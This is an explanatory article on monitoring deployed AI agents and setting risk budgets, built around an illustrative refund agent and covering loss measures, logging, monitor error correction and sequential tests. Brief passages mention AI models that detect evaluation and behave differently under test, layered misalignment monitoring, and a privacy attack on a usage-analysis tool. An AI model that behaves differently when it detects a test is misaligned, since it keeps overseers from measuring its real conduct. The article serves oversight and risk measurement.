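# Monitoring deployed AI systems and setting risk budgets

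## What a risk budget for a deployed AI system is

An organisation that sets a risk budget for an AI system decides in advance how much harm it will accept from that system over some period, then counts the system's use against that amount. When the budget runs low, it restricts the system by withdrawing a permission, sending more cases to a person, or switching the system off. To do this, it needs a fair idea of how much harm the system is causing, so it has to keep measuring the system after people start using it, which is usually called monitoring. The organisation that runs the system is the operator, which is often a different company from the developer, the organisation that trained the underlying model.

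The example here is an invented retailer that lets an AI agent handle its refund requests. An agent is an AI system that can take actions as well as write text, and this one can pay out money and open customer files. All figures given for the retailer below are illustrative.

### Why tests before release do not settle the matter

The retailer will have tested its agent before deploying it. Why not rely on the failure rates from those tests alone?

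Customers don't behave like testers. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) draws on three workshops and 87 papers for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. It notes that evaluators mostly work in controlled settings, which leave out the variety of real use. A test set for refunds contains the complaints that someone at the retailer thought of. Real customers send a photograph of the wrong receipt or paste in an email from a different shop, and some try to cheat.

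The agent can also give different answers to the same request on different runs, so a correct answer in a test is only one sample of its possible behaviour. More testing helps with this variation. Rao and colleagues raise another problem, that some models have detected when they were being evaluated, and more testing does not help much with it. If a model behaves differently when it detects a test, a larger test gives a more precise measurement of how it behaves under test, not of how it behaves in deployment.

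The system changes after it is tested. *CENTRY* (Banerjee and Raju, 2026), a mathematical proposal for tracking and regulating AI risk during operation, lists software updates, new data, different hardware, shifting user needs and contact with other AI systems as causes. In the retailer's case, the developer might release a new version of the model, the retailer might connect the agent to its loyalty-points database, or fraudsters might share a phrase that works on the agent. The old test results then no longer describe the system in use.

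*The CASE Framework* (Telukunta, Lilis and Baron, 2026) contrasts AI agents with older automation. A conventional program follows a fixed path, so approving the program also approves its behaviour. An agent chooses from an open set of actions depending on its inputs and memory, so approving the software no longer covers what it will do. This contrast is slightly overstated, because ordinary software also misbehaves in use and software teams were monitoring it long before modern AI. But the gap between what was approved and what the system does is wider for agents.

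Testing is still useful because it finds common failures before they hurt anyone, whereas monitoring finds them after they have affected real customers. But a test of 10,000 requests will almost certainly miss a failure that occurs once in 500,000.

### The loop

What the operator does instead is go round a loop.

1. Record. The retailer keeps the requests, the agent's actions and what came of them, such as a complaint or a payment that an accountant later reversed.
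2. Estimate. From these records its staff work out how often each kind of failure happens and what it costs, and from that how much loss to expect and how bad a bad month could be.
3. Compare. They set the estimate beside the budget.
4. Adjust. If the estimate is too high, they change the system, perhaps by lowering the largest refund the agent may pay alone or by cutting off its access to customer files. If plenty of budget is left, they may give the agent more freedom.
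5. Record again. The adjusted agent may fail at different rates, so the old estimates need checking.

Findings should travel backwards as well, into design and testing, as Rao and colleagues recommend. The fraudsters' phrase belongs in the next test set.

The loop always responds late. In Banerjee and Raju's formal statement of the problem, the operator chooses each restriction using only what has happened so far, and the restriction affects only what happens next. This delay is tolerable for wrong refunds, because there will be hundreds more and the retailer can prevent many of them. But once the agent has sent a customer's file to a stranger, no adjustment can undo the disclosure. The loop can only make another disclosure less likely, which is no help against a failure that an organisation could not survive even once.

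Someone must also have the authority to carry out step 4. *Embracing Risk*, a Google chapter on running large online services, acknowledges that its version of the loop depends on the reliability team having the authority to stop a launch. If a retailer's sales director can overrule every restriction, the retailer's monthly report does not work as a risk budget.

### Risk, tolerance and budget

Severity is the size of the loss when a failure occurs. Risk is the probability distribution of loss over a stated period, which gives the chance of each possible amount. The mean of that distribution is the expected loss. Banerjee and Raju define risk as this mean, the expected magnitude of harm over a time horizon. Their definition is common and easy to calculate with, but it can give the same score to a system that loses a little every day and one that loses a very large amount once a decade. It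 is better to use "risk" for the distribution and "expected loss" for its mean.

Value at risk (VaR) is the amount that the operator's losses will not exceed, with a stated probability. If the 95% VaR for a month is $200,000, then losses will be $200,000 or less in at least 95 months out of 100. Three American agencies required every bank with significant exposure to market prices to measure that exposure with its own VaR model (Federal Register, 1996). Expected shortfall (ES) is the average loss in the worst cases, such as the worst 5% of months.

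Risk tolerance is the most risk an organisation has decided to accept. The organisation has to choose this limit because no calculation produces it. When Google bought YouTube in 2006, it gave the site a lower reliability target than its products for businesses because new features mattered more at that stage. A risk budget is a limited amount of risk that the organisation assigns to one system, component or period. For example, the retailer might tolerate a certain loss across all its customer service and assign part of that to the refund agent. Banerjee and Raju write the condition as R ≤ B, meaning that risk must not exceed the budget, and divide B among datasets, hardware and models. They say they divide it this way for convenience, since the three can interact and nobody can reliably separate their effects by observing behaviour alone.

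People confuse risk budgets with several other controls, including spending limits, which cap what an agent uses or pays out. Telukunta and colleagues include ceilings on cost, running time and tokens (the units of text a model processes) in their list of controls. Such ceilings are good at stopping an agent stuck in a loop, but no spending limit would prevent an agent from sending a file to the wrong customer, because sending it costs almost nothing.

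An operator needs both access rules and a risk budget. An access rule determines whether an agent may take a single action, such as opening a particular file at a given time, regardless of how many requests came before. A risk budget adds up what goes wrong among the actions that the rules allowed.

A capability threshold applies to a model and marks a level of dangerous ability, such as skill at breaking into computer networks, at which a developer has committed to extra safeguards. The model behind the refund agent could be far below every such threshold and still cost the retailer a lot of money, because the loss comes from what the retailer has connected it to.

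Staying within a risk budget also does not make a use lawful. Banerjee and Raju put the legal check before any budget, and give the example of the EU AI Act, which prohibits some systems outright.

### Where the idea comes from

Operators of AI systems have taken the idea from older fields. In finance, the Basel Committee's *Calculation of RWA for market risk*, the international standard for the capital that banks hold against trading losses, requires defined limits for each trading desk and daily reports of any breaches and the bank's response. In software, Google's engineers set a reliability target for each service and treat the permitted shortfall as an error budget. Developers may release new versions while some of that budget remains. In nuclear safety, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) set a goal in 1986 that reactor accidents should add no more than 0.1% to the risk of prompt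 death that an average person living near a plant already faces from other accidents.

These precedents differ in how much evidence supports the number. Google can count failed requests by the thousand, but reactor accidents are too rare for that, so engineers have to model them. The NRC's goal was not a regulation, though it shaped later ones. The refund agent has some failures that are common enough to count and others that are so rare they have to be modeled.

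### The refund agent in numbers

The agent handles 100,000 requests a month. It pays a wrong refund in 0.4% of them, which makes 400 mistakes at $60 each, or $24,000. Once per 500,000 requests it discloses customer files to someone who should not have them. That makes 0.2 disclosures a month at $200,000 each, or $40,000. The expected monthly loss is $64,000. (Whether the $200,000 covers only the retailer's lawyers and lost custom, or the harm to the customers as well, is a choice somebody made in writing down the number.)

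No month will cost close to $64,000, because about 82% of months have no disclosure and cost roughly $24,000, while about 16% have one and cost roughly $224,000. The remaining months, just under 2%, have two or more.

These percentages assume that disclosures follow a Poisson distribution, which describes events that occur independently at a constant average rate. With an average of λ events a month, the chance of exactly k is e^(−λ) × λ^k / k!. For λ = 0.2, this gives 81.9% for no disclosure, 16.4% for one and 1.75% for two or more.

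More than 80% of months have no disclosure, so the 80% VaR for disclosures is zero. To cover 95% of months, the retailer must allow for one disclosure, so the 95% VaR is $200,000.

ES, the average loss over the worst 5% of months, takes more care to calculate. Months with two or more disclosures make up 1.75% of all months and cost about $414,000 on average. The remaining 3.25% are months with a single disclosure, which cost $200,000 each. ES is therefore (1.75 × $414,000 + 3.25 × $200,000) / 5, or about $275,000. Counting only enough single-disclosure months to reach 5% follows the definition for discrete losses in *Expected Shortfall* (Acerbi and Tasche, 2001).

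Other definitions of ES give different results. The Basel Committee defines ES as the average of losses exceeding the VaR. Taken literally, that includes only the months with two or more disclosures and gives $414,000. Averaging every month that costs $200,000 or more gives about $221,000. Acerbi and Tasche (2002) explain in *On the coherence of Expected Shortfall* that most definitions agree when losses vary smoothly but can differ when losses jump. The choice matters little for bank portfolios, whose losses are mostly smooth enough. A refund agent's disclosure losses come in jumps, so an operator that writes "ES" into a policy should include the formula.

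The same measures look quite different for wrong refunds. If the mistakes are independent, the monthly count typically differs from 400 by only about 20.

| Illustrative monthly loss | Wrong refunds | Disclosures |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss | $24,000 | $40,000 |
| 80% VaR | about $25,000 | $0 |
| 95% VaR | about $26,000 | $200,000 |
| 95% ES | about $26,500 | about $275,000 |

The choice of measure barely matters for wrong refunds. For disclosures it decides whether the retailer sees a problem at all.

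Expected loss doesn't show how much losses could vary. It also puts very different failures on one scale, which can mislead. Google's engineers give the example of a contacts application that may fail to load some profile pictures or may show one user's private contacts to another. They would fix the first fault quickly while the service ran, but would consider it right to take the whole service down for the second.

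The 80% VaR is zero, so it does not reflect disclosures at all. It is still zero at 81%, but at 82% it is $200,000. The VaR of two agents together can also exceed the sum of their individual VaRs. Suppose the retailer starts a second, identical agent whose disclosures are independent of the first one's. Each agent alone has an 80% VaR of zero, but the chance that neither has a disclosure in a given month is only 67%, so the 80% VaR for the pair is $200,000. This is why Acerbi and Tasche refuse to call VaR a risk measure. By their definition of ES, the 80% ES is $200,000 for each agent and about $270,000 for the pair. That is less than the $400,000 sum, as one would hope when the two are unlikely to fail together.

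The 95% VaR at least includes the loss from the first disclosure in a month, but not from any later ones. If a second disclosure in the same month brought a lawsuit and pushed that month's loss to $5 million, the 95% VaR would stay at $200,000, while the 95% ES would rise to about $1.9 million.

ES leaves out the ordinary months, when customers encounter most of the mistakes. It also relies on the part of the distribution with the fewest observations. Banks must compute ES daily at the 97.5% level under rules published by the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), and they have daily market prices to do it with. At that level, the refund agent's ES would be about $350,000, but the retailer would have to calculate it from a kind of event it sees once every five months.

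The length of the period matters as much as the measure. The chance of no disclosure falls from 82% over one month to 9% over twelve. A retailer that reported the monthly 80% VaR would report zero every month, despite a 91% chance of at least one disclosure during the year.

Every disclosure figure here depends on the Poisson assumption that disclosures occur one at a time and independently. But an update that matched customers to the wrong files could cause fifty disclosures in an afternoon. At $200,000 each, they would cost $10 million, a loss that has almost no probability under this calculation.

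## What operators can record about inputs, outputs and outcomes

If an update caused fifty disclosures in an afternoon, the retailer could reverse it and prevent more, but only once it knew that the disclosures had a single cause. It can find that out only if it has recorded which version of the agent handled each request, so it has to decide to keep that record before anything goes wrong.

### What a useful record contains

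Suppose a customer writes that a kettle arrived cracked and attaches a photograph. The agent looks up the order, refunds $60 and sends a reply. The retailer could record eight things about this request (the figures are again illustrative). The prompt in the third row is the retailer's standing instructions to the model.

| Field | In the kettle case | Question the retailer cannot answer without it |
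|---|---|---|
| Request | The message and photograph | Did the agent misjudge the claim, or did the customer lie? |
| Response | The reply and the $60 | What did the agent promise? |
| Model and prompt version | The version in use that day | Did an update make things worse? |
| Tools called | Order lookup, payment | Whose file did the agent open? |
| Permissions held | Refunds up to $200, all customer files | How much damage could it have done? |
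| Cost | Model charges, any staff time | Is the agent cheaper than a clerk? |
| Human override | None | Who prevented the loss, the agent or a clerk? |
| Outcome | No dispute after ten weeks | Was the refund right? |

Recording the version is most useful when failure rates change. Suppose the agent pays wrong refunds in 0.4% of requests before a mid-month update and 0.8% after it, for a total of 600 in 100,000 requests that month. Staff who have only the total would forecast another 600 next month. If they could split it by version, they would forecast 800 with the update and 400 without it. The update's date may not be enough to split the total, since companies often release a new version to a few customers first.

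Even a clean split can mislead if the requests changed at the same time as the update, as they would just after Christmas. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports that changes in users and tasks complicate comparisons between the company's own models. One remedy it describes is to take past conversations, remove identifying details and have different models continue from the same point. If the original session involved tools, a separate language model imitates the tools' answers, using the recorded calls and responses. A retailer could test a new version on last month's complaints in the same way, provided it had kept the order database's responses as well as the agent's queries. The imitation is imperfect, so a model may detect this kind of test too.

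Permissions should have their own field because a record of tool calls covers only what the agent did. An agent that opened 3,000 customer files this month might have had access to two million. If a fraudster takes control of it, the two million files it can open are a better guide to the possible loss than the 3,000 it did open.

Overrides are easy to leave out of the records because a mistake that somebody stops causes no loss. If a clerk cancels a $900 refund that the agent proposed, the refund never appears in the accounts. A retailer that doesn't record the cancellation will count the agent as reliable and may decide that it no longer needs the clerk. Similarly, OpenAI reports that safeguards that block actions also limit what it can learn about how a model would act without them.

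The clerk's time belongs under cost. Rao and colleagues list indirect costs such as human labour as a gap in current monitoring, which tends to track the computing bill. They also report that practitioners struggle to log systems whose parts run in different places. The retailer's agent, payment system and complaints desk probably each keep their own log. If a dispute reaches the finance department with only a card number, somebody has to work out by hand which request it belongs to. Copying each request's number into every system avoids most of this manual matching.

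### Content, metadata and outcomes

Content is the words and attachments in a request and its response. Metadata is information about the exchange, such as its time, the version, the tools called and the cost. Outcomes are what happened in the world afterwards.

Metadata is compact and easy to count. If the log records both the account that a request came from and the account whose file the agent opened, comparing them will find many disclosures without anyone having to read the content. But metadata can't show whether the kettle was cracked. Content helps with that, though it also includes customers' addresses and photographs of their kitchens, so the retailer has good reason to limit who reads it and to delete it early. Metadata isn't anonymous either. Rao and colleagues cite a warning from research on AI agents that timestamps and activity details could help an outsider identify a user,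 even when the user's identifier reveals nothing.

Outcomes matter most because they show whether a refund was wrong and what it cost. An honest customer with a cracked kettle and a fraudster using someone else's photograph can produce nearly the same content and metadata. The retailer learns the difference when the warehouse opens the return parcel, or when the real owner of the order disputes the refund weeks later. Such verified answers, often called ground truth, are frequently late, expensive or missing. Rao and colleagues list their absence among the barriers to monitoring whether a system works.

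The delay can make a steady agent look as if it is improving. Suppose, again with illustrative figures, that it pays 400 wrong refunds every month. Staff know of 120 of them by the end of that month, 300 a month later and 380 a month after that, and they never discover the last 20. On 30 June the records show 380 wrong refunds for April, 300 for May and 120 for June. Plotted by month, failures appear to fall by about two thirds, and if a new version was introduced in June, people will attribute the fall to it. The retailer might then raise the agent's refund limit even though the agent still pays as many wrong refunds as before.

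To avoid this, staff should file each outcome under the month of the request and compare months at the same age. At the end of May they knew of 120 wrong refunds for May, and at the end of June they know of 120 for June. They should also keep the content for at least as long as the slowest common outcome takes to arrive. If the retailer deletes messages after 30 days and a dispute comes in after 60, it will know that the agent failed but have little chance of finding out why.

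Operators will discover some failures only if they look for them. A customer whom the agent overpaid has no reason to report it, and a customer whose file went to a stranger may never find out. Surveys don't solve this. One participant in the NIST workshops expected customers to ignore pop-up surveys, or only the unhappy ones to answer. Complaints will therefore overstate some failures and miss others, so the retailer needs an accountant to check some refunds that nobody has complained about.

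### Six categories of monitoring

In NIST AI 800-4, published in March 2026, Rao and colleagues sort monitoring into six categories. They began with 23 papers and a draft list, and also asked three language models to propose categories from the papers' abstracts. In April and May 2025 they held three online workshops: one for federal experts, one for invited outsiders and a larger one with 157 attendees. Participants devised their own categories before seeing the draft. (The report gives total participation as over 250, but its attendance figures for the three workshops add up to 216.) Two reviewers then sorted the workshop statements into the categories. The team sorted excerpts from the literature, by then 87 papers, in the same way.

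| Category | What it covers | A measure for the refund agent | Use in a risk estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Whether the system still works as intended | Wrong refunds per 1,000 requests | Gives a failure rate, once outcomes are in |
| Operations | Whether the service stays consistent | Hours offline | Gives direct counts |
| Human factors | Quality and clarity for the people involved | Overrides, complaints | Partial, since few people complain |
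| Security | Exposure to attack and misuse | Fraud attempts blocked, files opened for the wrong account | Partial, since successful attacks may go unnoticed |
| Compliance | Fit with laws, standards and rules | Refunds refused against consumer law | Mostly pass or fail, sometimes with a known fine |
| Large-scale impacts | Wide effects on people | Unequal treatment of groups of customers | Rarely gives a usable number |

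The first two columns follow NIST. The measures and the judgements about their use are applications to the invented retailer.

Workshops and reviews of papers are good for collecting practitioners' concerns, but they can't rank the categories by how much loss they cause. Operations received relatively little attention in both the workshops and the papers, yet it is the category where operators can most easily get reliable numbers. Perhaps people had less to say about it because software teams have measured downtime for years.

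Most of a risk estimate comes from functionality metrics, such as the refund agent's 0.4% rate of wrong refunds. Security counts are harder to interpret on their own. If the retailer blocks 100 fraud attempts this month after 50 last month, fraud may have doubled or the filter may have improved.

Large-scale impacts are the hardest to quantify. Rao and colleagues cite earlier work on harm that is spread over thousands of people and may be unobservable in any one case. Suppose the refund agent gave slightly smaller refunds to customers who write poor English. Each would lose a few dollars, and none would have grounds to complain. The retailer could find the pattern by comparing average refunds between groups, but only if it knew something about who its customers are, and workshop participants said operators often lack this information. Anyone who leaves large-scale impacts out of a risk estimate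 should state the omission, because otherwise readers will assume these impacts are zero.

### Tiered review

The retailer's staff won't read all 100,000 conversations a month, but tiered review can narrow down which ones they need to see. A cheap automatic screen checks every conversation and passes suspicious ones to a slower, more expensive reviewer, which passes the worst to a person. For the refund agent, the screen could be a few fixed rules that flag any refund above $100 or any second refund to the same card. A language model could then compare each flagged conversation with the order history, and a clerk could review the ones it marks as doubtful.

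In an illustrative month, the screen flags 3,000 requests, including 320 of the 400 wrong refunds. Later reviewers see only the flagged requests, so more careful review would not catch the other 80.

OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (29 October 2026) describes layered monitoring of this kind for behaviour the company did not intend. It starts with light automatic checks and ends with human responders. According to the business news site NDTV Profit, OpenAI also sends a random 5% of the activity that passed the first checks to further review, to find what they missed. Some sensitive work, including reinforcement learning runs for its most advanced models, skips the first checks and goes straight to an AI reviewer.

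The random sample lets an operator estimate how many problems its screen missed. If the retailer checked 5% of the 97,000 requests that the screen had passed, it would read 4,850 more conversations and could expect to find about four of the 80 missed refunds. Staff would have to account for the small number of cases found and for reviewers' mistakes before trusting any total.

The sample is almost useless for finding disclosures. The agent makes 0.2 disclosures a month, so even if the screen missed every one, a 5% sample would find one about every 100 months. Comparing account numbers works much better, and the retailer can do it on every request.

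### Clio and the study of use in aggregate

Tiered review targets failures that someone has described in advance. An operator may also want to know how people use a system in general, preferably without staff reading private conversations. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) presents a tool that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, built for this.

Clio first has a language model summarise chosen aspects of each conversation, such as its topic, and tells it to leave out private details. It then converts each summary into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and groups summaries with similar numbers. A second model reads a sample from each group and writes a title and short description, again without private details. Clio discards any group with too few accounts or conversations, and a last model checks the descriptions and removes groups that still contain private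 information. Analysts see only the remaining groups, arranged from broad subjects to narrow ones.

To test Clio, Tamkin and colleagues generated 19,476 artificial conversations whose topics they knew. Clio put 94% in the right broad category, compared with 5% for random guessing. A run over 100,000 conversations, as many as the refund agent handles in a month, cost about $49. Clio also found patterns that no single conversation would have revealed, including a network of automated accounts producing spam to attract search engines. Someone could abuse the refund agent in a similar way by using 200 accounts to send claims that each look ordinary. But the published results left out business customers, including companies that build products on the model, so a retailer in that position would have had to run a similar tool itself.

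Anthropic has since renamed the tool Anthropic Insights. In August 2026 it presented a pilot that let outside researchers study Claude usage, and reported that a third-party privacy audit had failed to identify any user. However, using a local copy of the tool and artificial medical conversations, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) showed in *CLIOPATRA* that an outsider could recover a target's medical history in up to 65% of cases despite the layers of protection. Anthropic acknowledged the overall risk, questioned how feasible such an attack would be, and described mitigations it was exploring. Annamalai and colleagues doubt these will be enough without a formal privacy guarantee, which they say another system, Urania, provides. Tamkin and colleagues had considered formal guarantees and judged them difficult to apply to a tool that produces rich written descriptions.

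Even if Clio protected privacy perfectly, its design would leave out rare failures, the detail that a risk estimate needs most. Annamalai and colleagues give 50 conversations as an example of the minimum group size. At one disclosure per 500,000 requests, the refund agent would take about 21 years to produce 50 disclosures. Even then, Clio probably wouldn't group them together, because it sorts conversations by topic and would put a disclosure made in a conversation about a kettle with other conversations about kettles.

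Wrong refunds are common enough to form a group of their own, but a tool that misfiles 6% of conversations by broad topic is too imprecise to measure a failure that occurs in 0.4% of them. The retailer could use such a tool to discover a kind of complaint it had not thought of, but it would have to check the individual records to count how often the agent gets that complaint wrong.

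## Estimating failure rates from monitored samples

At three minutes each, checking 100,000 refund requests would take the retailer's clerks 5,000 hours a month. Suppose the retailer gives most of this work to a monitor, a language model that reads every conversation and flags the refunds that look wrong. In one month it flags 1.3% of requests. It would be natural to report that the agent fails 1.3% of the time, but that would be more than three times too high. (The retailer's figures are illustrative throughout.)

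### Correcting for the monitor's mistakes

A monitor's sensitivity is the share of real failures that it flags. Its false-positive rate is the share of correct cases that it flags. Suppose the retailer's monitor has a sensitivity of 80% and a false-positive rate of 1%. It flags 320 of the agent's 400 wrong refunds and misses 80. It also flags 1% of the other 99,600 requests, which adds 996 false alarms. Only about a quarter of the 1,316 flags are real failures, because there are 249 times as many correct cases as wrong refunds.

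The flag rate therefore has two parts:

flag rate = sensitivity × true rate + false-positive rate × (1 − true rate)

Collecting the terms that contain the true rate gives:

flag rate = false-positive rate + (sensitivity − false-positive rate) × true rate

Subtracting the false-positive rate from both sides and dividing gives the correction:

true rate = (flag rate − false-positive rate) / (sensitivity − false-positive rate)

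For the retailer, this is (1.316% − 1%) / (80% − 1%), or 0.4%. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives the same correction for language models that grade other models and credits it to Rogan and Gladen, who published it in 1978 for disease screening.

The correction works well only if the retailer knows the false-positive rate very precisely. If the true rate is 1.2% but the retailer believes it is 1%, the monitor flags about 1,515 requests and the correction gives a failure rate of 0.65% instead of 0.40%. If the true rate is 0.6%, the monitor flags about 918 requests and the correction gives −0.10%. *A Priori Determination of the Pretest Probability* (2024), which deals with medical tests, warns of such meaningless negative estimates.

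The retailer might not be able to measure the false-positive rate precisely enough. If its clerks checked 2,000 correct refunds and found that the monitor had flagged 20, the true false-positive rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.6% to 1.5%. The corrected estimate of the failure rate would then range from below zero to almost 0.9%.

The correction is more useful for common events. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applies it to a model that sorted 65,704 pairs of items from different reviewers into similar and not similar. On 164 pairs with known answers, the model correctly labelled 61 of the 70 similar pairs and wrongly labelled 3 of the other 94 as similar, a false-positive rate of 3.2%. That rate matters little if a third of all pairs are similar, but for a failure that occurs in 0.4% of cases, false positives would far outnumber real failures. The calculation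 also assumes that the model's error rates are the same across all 65,704 pairs.

### Why people must check a random sample

The correction cannot estimate the failure rate when the monitor flags nothing. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied an agent that takes food and drink orders for a Singapore coffee brand. Its automatic check passed all 100 conversations in one batch, but human review confirmed 23 distinct defects in them. When the flag rate is zero, the corrected failure rate is zero or negative, regardless of the true rate.

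The check reacted only to crashes, missing replies and a few fixed rules. A language model had noted suspected bugs in 125 of 220 conversations, but nobody had connected its notes to the check. The researchers generated these conversations and included many of the kinds that the check handled worst, so the check would probably do better with real customers. An operator that saw only the check's results would still have had no reason to look further.

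The retailer's clerks should therefore check a random sample of the month's requests, whether or not the monitor flagged them. Suppose they check 2,000 and find eight wrong refunds, or 0.4%. The 95% confidence interval for the true rate is roughly 0.17% to 0.79%. At a true rate of 0.17%, only one sample in 40 would contain eight or more errors, and at 0.79%, only one in 40 would contain eight or fewer. That range puts the cost of the month's wrong refunds between $10,000 and $47,000.

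Halving the width of the interval requires checking about four times as many cases. If the clerks checked 8,000 requests and found 32 errors, the interval would be 0.27% to 0.56%, and the work would take 400 hours.

They can estimate the failure rate more precisely in the same review time by checking flagged requests at a higher rate than unflagged ones. Suppose they check all 1,316 flagged requests and confirm 320 wrong refunds. They then check a random 5% of the requests that the monitor passed, as in tiered review, and find four more. Each of the four represents 20 passed requests, so the best estimate is 80 misses, but the true figure could be anywhere from 22 to 205. Adding the 320 confirmed failures gives a failure rate between 0.34% and 0.52%. A plain random sample of the same total size would give a wider range, about 0.26% to 0.59%.

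The retailer also learns that the monitor's sensitivity is between 61% and 94%, which it could not have learned from the flags alone. If the clerks had found no misses in the 5% sample, there could still have been some outside it.

Clerks make mistakes too. When two people separately labelled 80 of the ordering agent's conversations, one marked 15 as defective and the other marked nine, and most of the differences were real defects that one of them had missed. When failures are rare, the bigger worry is correct cases being marked as wrong. If clerks mark one correct refund in 500 as wrong, a sample of 2,000 will include about four of these mistakes, and the estimated failure rate will rise from 0.4% to 0.6%. A second clerk can catch most of them by rechecking the dozen or so refunds marked as wrong.

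### Combining machine labels with human ones

Suppose the retailer has its 2,000 randomly chosen human labels and machine labels for all 100,000 requests. Prediction-powered inference is a way of using both. It starts from the failure rate that people found in the sample, then adjusts it according to whether the sample looks typical to the machine:

estimate = human failure rate in the sample + w × (flag rate outside the sample − flag rate in the sample)

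The weight w determines how much the machine labels count. Suppose the clerks found failures in 0.40% of the 2,000 requests they sampled, and the monitor flagged 1.60% of those requests but 1.31% of the rest. The sample happened to contain more suspicious requests than usual, so it probably contained more failures too. With w = 0.24, the estimate falls to about 0.33%.

A badly chosen weight can increase the variance of the estimate. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) gives the best weight as the covariance between human and machine labels divided by the variance of the machine labels, with a small adjustment for the sample sizes. For the refund agent, this weight is about 0.24, and using it reduces the variance by 19%, as much as about 460 extra human checks would. A weight of 1 would make the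 variance 2.7 times as large as with human labels alone, because three quarters of the flags are false alarms and each one adds noise.

So 98,000 machine labels are worth only a few hundred human ones here, though they would be worth more if the monitor had fewer false alarms. The method's main advantage is that it does not depend on an old measurement of the monitor's errors. It compares the monitor's labels with human labels on this month's requests, so the estimate is right on average even if the monitor is poor. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports that a version of this method also degrades more gradually than the correction as monitors get worse. The weight it gives the monitor's labels falls towards zero, so the estimate relies on the human sample, whereas the correction divides by a number close to zero.

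### Looking at a running total

A 95% interval is as reliable as stated if staff calculate it once, at a sample size they fixed in advance. But a retailer monitoring its agent will check the failure rate every day and act when it looks bad. If staff test a running total ten times at the 5% level while nothing is wrong, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 19%, and it grows with further tests.

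*Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) evaluates a method it describes as standard industry practice, which is to repeat a 5% significance test on a moving window whenever a new observation arrives. The method raised a false alarm in 75% of the streams in which nothing had changed.

The remedy is an anytime-valid bound. A 95% anytime-valid bound has at least a 95% chance of holding at all times together, so staff can check the results as often as they like and stop sampling at any point.

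The retailer can build such a test by keeping score as if betting against the claim that the failure rate is at most 0.4%. The score starts at 1, doubles for every wrong refund that clerks find in a random sample, and is multiplied by about 0.996 for every correct one. If the claim is true, the score does not grow on average, and by Ville's inequality the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most one in 20. If the failure rate is 0.8%, the score tends to grow and reaches 20 after roughly 2,000 checks. Staff can look at the score at any time, but they need somewhat more evidence than a single planned test would require.

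Zhang, Cai and colleagues combine this idea with prediction-powered inference. Before deployment, the operator uses labelled cases to calculate an upper bound on the system's normal failure rate. After deployment, the operator keeps updating an anytime-valid lower bound on the average failure rate so far. An alarm sounds when the lower bound exceeds the upper bound by more than a chosen tolerance. The chance of ever raising a false alarm stays below a limit the operator sets, however inaccurate the machine labels are. This guarantee requires a continuing supply of randomly drawn cases with true labels.

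In one experiment, Zhang, Cai and colleagues monitored a small language model answering questions, using one true label and 15 machine labels at each step. From step 200 they gave it harder questions, and its average failure rate passed the permitted level at step 280. Their method raised the alarm at around step 500, compared with about 530 for a method that used only the true labels. In an image task, a method that used no true labels from the deployment period never raised the alarm.

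The machine labels shortened the delay, but most of it remained. The experiments also allowed a 25% chance of a false alarm, which many operators would find too high, and a stricter limit would make detection slower. An average over the whole deployment reacts slowly after a long good period. If the refund agent failed in 0.4% of requests for eleven months and in 0.8% during the twelfth, its average for the year would be 0.43%. The method is designed to detect lasting deterioration, so a retailer worried about a sudden change would do better to start a new average at each update.

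Operators may also save effort by choosing which cases people check. In *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing*, Gao, Hu and colleagues (2026) are more likely to send people cases whose correct labels are hard to predict, but they give every case some chance of selection. They weight each checked case by the inverse of that chance, just as each miss in the retailer's 5% sample counted for 20. On a dataset of human preferences between chatbots' answers, they needed about 870 human labels to reach an interval ten percentage points wide, against 1,100 for the best competing method. An interval that wide would be useless for a 0.4% failure rate, though the principle still applies. The saving isn't guaranteed. Li cites a proof that, with enough data, choosing cases by uncertainty does no better than checking a fixed share when estimating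 an average with prediction-powered methods.

### Stopping a single bad output

A failure rate describes a month of refunds, but the retailer also wants to stop a particular wrong refund before paying it. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) tests a simple design for this. A second model scores the output as it is generated, and an alarm sounds the first time the score falls below a threshold. The operator sets the threshold using past outputs that people have labelled as safe or unsafe.

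The operator can limit either false alarms or missed detections. The limit holds on average over possible sets of labelled examples or, with a more cautious threshold, for all but a small share of them. In both cases, the labelled examples must resemble the outputs the system will produce in use.

Schirmer and colleagues tested the design on step-by-step solutions to math problems and on harmful conversations. It usually kept false alarms within the chosen limit. On the math problems, it flagged bad solutions after about half their steps, while a more complex method flagged them later but caught more in the end. Results depended heavily on the scoring model. One trained for the task caught nearly all harmful outputs, while a general safety model caught fewer than 80% of successful attacks in another dataset. At a false-alarm rate near 30%, the separate scoring model caught more than 90% of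 wrong math solutions, while the generating model's own confidence in its words, a signal that takes less compute, caught about half.

These guarantees don't give the retailer a failure rate. If the false positive rate is guaranteed to stay below 1%, it could still be 0.6%, and the correction requires the actual rate. Guaranteeing a limit on missed detections also requires labelled failures. With the averaged version of the guarantee, a 5% limit requires at least 19, even if the monitor catches all of them. At 0.2 disclosures a month, the refund agent would take about eight years to produce that many.

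### Finding out why the rate moved

Suppose the monitor flagged 1.3% of requests last month and flags 1.6% this month. The cause may be a change in customers' requests, the agent's model, or the monitor. A different test isolates each cause.

| Possible cause | What to hold fixed | Test | Result that points to this cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed monitor | Old cases and their human labels | Have the current monitor score them again | Its scores differ from before |
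| Changed model | Requests and monitor | Run stored requests through both versions | The new version fails more often |
| Changed inputs | Model and monitor | Compare human-checked failure rates within each type of request | Rates within types hold steady while the mix shifts |

Changes in the monitor are the easiest to overlook. The monitor often runs on another company's service, and that company can change it without notice. Li detects such changes with a fixed set of human-labeled cases, which he calls anchors. The current monitor rescores one anchor at regular intervals, and an anytime-valid test checks for a change in the gap between its scores and the human labels. Changes in the agent or its customers cannot affect old cases, so any real shift in the gap must come from the monitor.

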